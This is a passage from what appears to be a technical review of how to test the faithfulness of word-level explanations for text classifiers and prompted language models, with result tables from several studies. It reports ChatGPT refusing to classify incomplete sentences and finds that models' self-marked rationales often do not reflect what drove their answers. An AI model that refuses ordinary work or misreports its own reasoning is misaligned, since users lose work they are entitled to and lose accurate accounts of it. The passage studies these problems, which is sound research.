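Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the reduced texts had become familiar to the classifier. Scoring methods don't pick words at random, so training on random masks might not have prepared the classifier for texts masked by these methods. They used a statistical test to compare the network's internal vectors on texts masked by each scoring method with its vectors on validation texts. Only classifiers with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing means only that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that the texts are familiar.

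The scoring methods that mask words themselves did best. On SST, word omission scored 171% and beam search 187% on the measure from recursive ROAR, compared with 40% for the norm of the gradient. Scores can exceed 100% because a method that separates evidence for and against a class can push the classifier towards the wrong answer. The masking methods may have scored higher partly because they resemble the test, as Ju and colleagues found for other removal metrics.

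It is less certain that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. Madsen and colleagues did not measure faithfulness on ordinary classifiers, because they consider that measurement invalid. They instead compared their results with those from recursive ROAR, where the gradient norm had scored only 26% on SST. They call this comparison imperfect because both the classifiers and the tests differ.

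### Removing part of every word

Zhao and Aletras changed the measures and left the classifier alone. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, introduced the "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Instead of removing whole words, these set a random share of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise

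Here ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. For soft sufficiency, q is the word's importance score a, and for soft comprehensiveness it is 1 − a. If "superb" has a score of 0.35, soft sufficiency keeps about 269 of the 768 numbers in its BERT embedding, while soft comprehensiveness removes about that many. The formulas for the two measures otherwise stay the same. The soft measures don't require a rationale length, and they can give different results for two methods that select the same words but score them differently.

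Zhao and Aletras tested the measures by diagnosticity, meaning how often a measure prefers a real explanation to a random one. They used five scoring methods on four datasets:

| Measure | SST | Evidence Inference | AG News | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, ordinary | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Comprehensiveness, soft | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
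| Sufficiency, ordinary | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Sufficiency, soft | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better on average, but soft comprehensiveness did slightly worse on MultiRC and soft sufficiency clearly worse on AG News.

Ties, which count as losses, may partly explain why the average is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The measures treat any rise in confidence as no change, so two rationales tie if confidence rises for both. If 30% of pairs were ties, a diagnosticity of 0.394 would mean that the real explanation beat random scores in 56% of the remaining pairs. With no ties, random scores would have won 61% of the time.

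Zhao and Aletras do not report how many pairs tied. They suggest other causes: some scoring methods select the same word repeatedly, and others give every word nearly the same score. Ties seem unlikely to explain everything, because the ordinary measures average over five rationale lengths. Two comprehensiveness scores tie at zero only if neither rationale lowers the classifier's confidence at any of these lengths, even when half the text is removed.

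Earlier results make the low values even more puzzling. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's study of reviews, scaled attention had twice the average comprehensiveness of random scores on SST, but here it beat them on only 35% of SST texts. This could happen if it won by large margins and lost by small ones, or if many pairs tied. A program could also easily count pairs with undefined normalised scores as losses. The improvement from 0.394 to 0.529 is hard to interpret without separate counts of wins, ties and undefined scores.

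The soft measures also don't control how much of the text they remove. A method that scores every word 0.9 removes 90% of the numbers, while one that scores every word 0.1 removes 10%, although neither ranks any word above another. For one news item, soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 for integrated gradients and 0.003 for random scores, while the ordinary measure gave 0.186 and 0.194. The gap in the soft measure could come from the amount removed as well as from the choice of words. The 2026 work on controlled retained information is an attempt to correct this.

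Partly erased embeddings may be no closer to a classifier's training data than text with missing words. Zhao and Aletras point out that their method is a form of dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of the numbers in a network to zero. But dropout in training normally zeroes a small, fixed share of the numbers, while the soft measures can erase almost all of a word's embedding. Higher diagnosticity doesn't show that these inputs resemble the training data.

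### Language models that learn from masked text

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs that learns to fill in masked tokens during pre-training. The training procedure masks a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from 0 to 100%, so the model should learn that a mask token means no information at that position. Most language models learn only to predict the next token and have no token with this meaning. Guide Labs considers both padding tokens and zero embeddings unfamiliar to these models.

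Guide Labs also defines a faithful explanation as one that correctly predicts the effect of changing the input (agreement), where the changes are of a kind used in the model's training (validity). Comprehensiveness on an ordinary BERT classifier would fail the validity condition, however much the probability fell.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. So learning from masked text is practical for a general language model, at least at this size.

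The masks do not make every explanation method valid, though. Guide Labs scores input tokens with integrated gradients, using the mask token's embedding as the baseline. It says the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask to the actual word, but this seems true only of the two ends. The states in between are blends of the two embeddings, while in training each position held either a mask or a word. Replacing whole tokens with masks, as word omission and comprehensiveness do, matches the training much better.

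A classifier built on such a model may also stop handling masks correctly after fine-tuning. BERT is pre-trained with masks too, and Madsen and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on complete texts can make it forget them. A developer who fine-tuned a model like Steerling-8B would need to keep some masked texts in the training data, or check afterwards that the classifier still treats a mask as missing information.

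## Rationales named by prompted language models

Many people now classify texts by prompting a large language model instead of fine-tuning a classifier like BERT. The model can also list the words behind its answer. For the film review, it might answer "positive" and name "superb" and "moved". This self-marked rationale is extractive, so one can test it by removing words. But the model produces it in the same way as any other text, whereas a scoring method calculates a defined quantity, such as a gradient or the effect of removing a word.

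### How prompting changes the test

With an open model, a developer can read the probability of the answer "positive" and calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness as before. Commercial services may return only text, so Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, prompted ChatGPT for a confidence score between 0 and 1.

These numbers were mostly round and often didn't change when words were removed. For "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", the confidence was 0.90 with or without "ever". It fell to 0.80 without "greatest" and stayed there when "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" were also removed. Removing "One" caused the largest fall, to 0.50. Across all the sentences, word omission scored 54.5% of words at exactly zero with one prompt and 82.6% with another.

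ChatGPT also sometimes refused to classify incomplete sentences, so Huang and colleagues instructed it to do its best with whatever it received. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) instead replaced the removed words with a redaction marker and allowed "unknown" as an answer. They counted a rationale marked by the model as faithful if the model couldn't classify the text without it.

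This works when all the evidence supports the same label. But if the film review loses "superb" and "moved", a model may reasonably answer "negative", because the complaint about the slow plot remains. Removing the rationale changed the answer, but the model can still classify the text. Forcing the model to guess has a different drawback, because a guess made without evidence may match the original answer by chance.

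Prompted models are also sensitive to wording. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that changing the spacing or punctuation can change the answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers in different runs. Some labels will therefore flip no matter which words are removed. Repeating the original prompt, and removing random words as a control, would show how many labels flip this way.

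Asking for a rationale can also change the prediction. ChatGPT classified 92% of sentences correctly when it only had to classify them, 88% when it then had to score every word, and 85% when it scored the words first. Scores that come first can influence the answer because the model generates the answer from text that includes them. The rationale still isn't faithful by construction, unlike in a select-then-predict design, because the model also reads the full text. The drop to 88%, a difference of only four sentences, must have another cause, probably the longer instructions. Asking for the rationale in a later message is therefore safer when the goal is to explain an answer to a plain prompt.

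### Early comparisons with scoring methods

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's own word scores with LIME and word omission on 100 SST sentences:

| Order | Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Raw sufficiency (lower is better) | Labels flipped by removing the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Scores first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
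| Scores first | Word omission | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Answer first | ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |
| Answer first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Answer first | Word omission | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |

They conclude that ChatGPT's scores are about as faithful as LIME's and take much less computation. LIME needed an average of 183 runs and about 20 minutes per sentence, while ChatGPT produced its scores along with the answer. But when they removed only about the top fifth of the words, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.17 and 0.18 for the two orders, and ChatGPT's was 0.11 for both.

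The study had no random scores as a control, so it can't show that any of the three methods did well. Huang and colleagues suspect that the rounded confidence numbers kept the measures from separating good explanations from bad ones. ChatGPT's word scores were also rounded. Sentences averaged 18.2 words but had only 2.7 different scores on average when ChatGPT scored the words first. When the prompt included worked examples, ChatGPT tended to copy the scores that particular words had in them rather than measure its own behaviour.

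Madsen and colleagues tested five open models on film reviews, two kinds of multiple-choice question and a task about whether one text follows from another. They found no consistent pattern. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, named words that passed the test on only two of the four tasks, neither of them film reviews. Mistral, with 7 billion, was far better than the others at naming the important words in film reviews. Changing the prompt made little difference to the large Llama 2 model's results. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general, though they acknowledge that a failure may reflect the prompt rather than the model's ability.

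Their test didn't limit the number of words, so a model could pass by naming nearly all of them. It also had no scoring method for comparison. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, addressed both problems. They asked each model for as many words as people had marked, masked those words and counted how many labels flipped. The tasks included E-SNLI and MedicalBios, in which the model identifies a medical profession from a biography. The table gives the percentage of flipped labels:

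| Task and model | Self-marked | Input times gradient | Random | Human-marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI, Mistral, fine-tuned | 16.3 | 41.3 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| E-SNLI, Llama 2, fine-tuned | 33.0 | 46.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| E-SNLI, Llama 3, fine-tuned | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |
| MedicalBios, Mistral, fine-tuned | 8.9 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 14.2 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 2, fine-tuned | 14.2 | 16.8 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
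| MedicalBios, Llama 3, fine-tuned | 16.1 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 22.3 |
| MedicalBios, Mistral, as released | 19.3 | 28.4 | 5.5 | 44.0 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 2, as released | 20.6 | 37.4 | 15.9 | 50.5 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 3, as released | 36.9 | 28.8 | 4.5 | 40.5 |

After fine-tuning, input times gradient beat the self-marked words for every model on both tasks, by about 3 or 4 points on FEVER. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that scoring methods are more faithful in all cases. This is true of the best scoring method in each case, but not of attention, which did no better than the self-marked words in four of the nine cases.

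Fine-tuning may also have put the self-marked words at a disadvantage, because it taught the models to classify and could have made them worse at following a request to list words. On E-SNLI, the F1 score for agreement between Llama 3's self-marked words and the human-marked ones fell from 43 to 30 after fine-tuning. For two of the three models, the self-marked words did worse than random words on that task, perhaps partly because the models named too few words or words that weren't in the text.

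The bottom rows are closer to how people use prompted models. Llama 3, the newest of the three, classified 83% of the biographies correctly without fine-tuning, and the words it marked flipped more labels than the words picked by any scoring method. Its lead over the best scoring method is only eight or nine texts, but it is a reason not to treat the fine-tuned results as conclusive.

### What the model can answer without the text

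Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models because the test had failed on two tasks without fine-tuning. On FEVER, masking the entire input changed only 1.7% of Mistral's answers and 1.3% of Llama 3's, and the models mostly gave one default label regardless of the input. But masking a few random words changed 12.2% and 12.7% of the answers. Masking the entire input removes all support for the original answer, yet it changed fewer answers, so the changes from random masking look more like a reaction to damaged text than a loss of support.

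A model may also answer from what it learned in training. In one FEVER example, the task is to decide whether evidence supports the claim that the Lincoln–Douglas debates took place in Alton, Illinois. A language model's training data probably mentioned these debates many times, so the model could answer correctly with the evidence masked. Every rationale would then have nearly perfect sufficiency and almost no comprehensiveness. Normalising would not help, because the null difference would be close to zero.

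Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that an unchanged answer can indicate that the rationale is unfaithful. This follows only if the model also did not use the evidence when it was present. The model may instead have used the evidence at first and relied on memorized information after the evidence was removed. As with "dull" and "boring", either source could support the answer alone, but masking the text doesn't remove what the model has memorized. Changing the evidence would be more informative than removing it. If the text listed every town except Alton and the answer switched to "refutes", the model must have used the text.

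### Evidence from newer models

Brandl and Eberle (2024) reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They found that the words that language models marked as their rationales were faithful, while relevance propagation and input times gradient tended to pick out structural and formatting tokens. The current version of the study covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which classified film-review sentences, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles and checked claims about the climate.

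Such tokens are not necessarily a mistake, because the answer may depend heavily on the prompt's instructions and markers. But a user who asks why a review is positive wants words from the review, so a fair comparison would rank only those words for every method. For sentiment and forced labour, Brandl and Eberle also asked for rationales only when the model had answered correctly, so those results don't cover the errors that a developer would most want to understand.

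In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two versions of Tulu 2, a model built on Llama 2, for the most important word in a text. On a set of tweets, redacting the word named by the smaller version changed the predicted sentiment in 12.4% of cases, compared with 34.2% for the word with the highest word-omission score.

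Word omission is nearly optimal on a test that removes a single word, so its 34.2% is roughly the best possible result. The model therefore found a decisive word in about a third of the texts that had one.

Doi and colleagues then trained the models to imitate word omission by naming the words it had found. On new tweets, the smaller version's rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0%. Training on the correct labels alone made little difference on the tweets. Rates rose in five of six combinations of model and task, but fell from 24.8% to 19.9% for the smaller version on AG News.

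Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to report what had influenced their answers. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the answer changed. They then rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out if it had not. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, both with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. These explanations were free text, but the near-zero starting point suggests that such models don't reliably report influences without special training, which is also relevant to extractive rationales.

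### Longer answers

A prompted model often writes some reasoning before it gives a label. One way to adapt sufficiency and comprehensiveness is to keep the original output fixed and measure how likely the model finds it after reading the reduced text:

average log-probability = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | text, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here y₁ to y_T are the output tokens. Averaging prevents long outputs from scoring worse just because they have more tokens. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency then measure the drop in this average rather than the drop in a label's probability.

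Keeping the output fixed can hide a word's effect on the label. Suppose the model wrote "the reviewer loved the acting" before "positive". With that sentence still in place, removing "superb" from the review will hardly affect the final label. If the model writes new reasoning instead, the removal can affect the label, but the two outputs no longer match token by token.

Scoring methods face the same difficulty. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue that the common practice of adding up each word's direct effect on the output misses effects that pass through earlier parts of the output. Their method sets negative scores to zero, rescales the influences on each output token to sum to one, and traces influence along every path back to the prompt. Suppose the label gets 0.8 of its influence from the reasoning and 0.2 directly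 from "moved", while the reasoning gets 0.9 from "superb" and 0.1 from "moved". "Superb" then has an influence of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on the label, all of it through the reasoning, and "moved" has an influence of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

This method improved the faithfulness of existing scoring methods by up to 40% on average on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. However, setting negative scores to zero discards evidence against the label, such as the word "drags", which is a drawback for classification. The method makes no difference when the answer is a single token.

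None of this is possible if a service returns only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on many of the closed model's responses to score how well a prompt and a response fit together. A second network then selects prompt sentences so that those selected fit the response well and those left out fit it badly. These two aims correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but the scores come from the first network, so the faithfulness of the selected sentences depends on how well that network imitates the closed model.

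### Whether to trust a self-marked rationale

Self-marked rationales are practical because they take almost no extra computation and don't require access to the model's weights or probabilities. They also contain some real information, since they beat random words in all three models on MedicalBios, with and without fine-tuning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly found that free-text explanations helped other models predict the explained model's behaviour and corrected up to about a third of those models' wrong predictions.

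The objection to these rationales is that a model can name the right words without any access to its own workings. Madsen and colleagues note that if a model imitates people well both when it classifies and when it explains, its explanations will pass the test anyway. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that the words Gemma and Llama 3 models marked often correlated well with human marks but did not fully follow the models' decision process. In every row of the results table from Fayyaz and colleagues, words marked by people flipped more labels than words the models marked, though the people knew nothing about the models.

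Imitating human rationales produces faithful ones as long as the model classifies for the reasons a person would. If the model instead relies on a shortcut such as the word "ending", it would still name "superb" and "moved", as a person would. A gradient or word-omission score can also miss the shortcut, but it does depend on how the model responds to "ending".

A self-marked rationale therefore deserves less trust than one from a scoring method that has clearly beaten random scores on the same model and task, but at least as much as one from an untested method, since attention did no better in several of these comparisons. With a closed model, the self-marked words are a reasonable first guess, which the developer can test against rationales of the same length chosen at random and by word omission. The developer can also insert a phrase that changes the answer, as Cheah and colleagues did,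 and check whether the model's rationale includes it. If it usually doesn't, the model's rationales for ordinary texts are unlikely to reveal a shortcut either.
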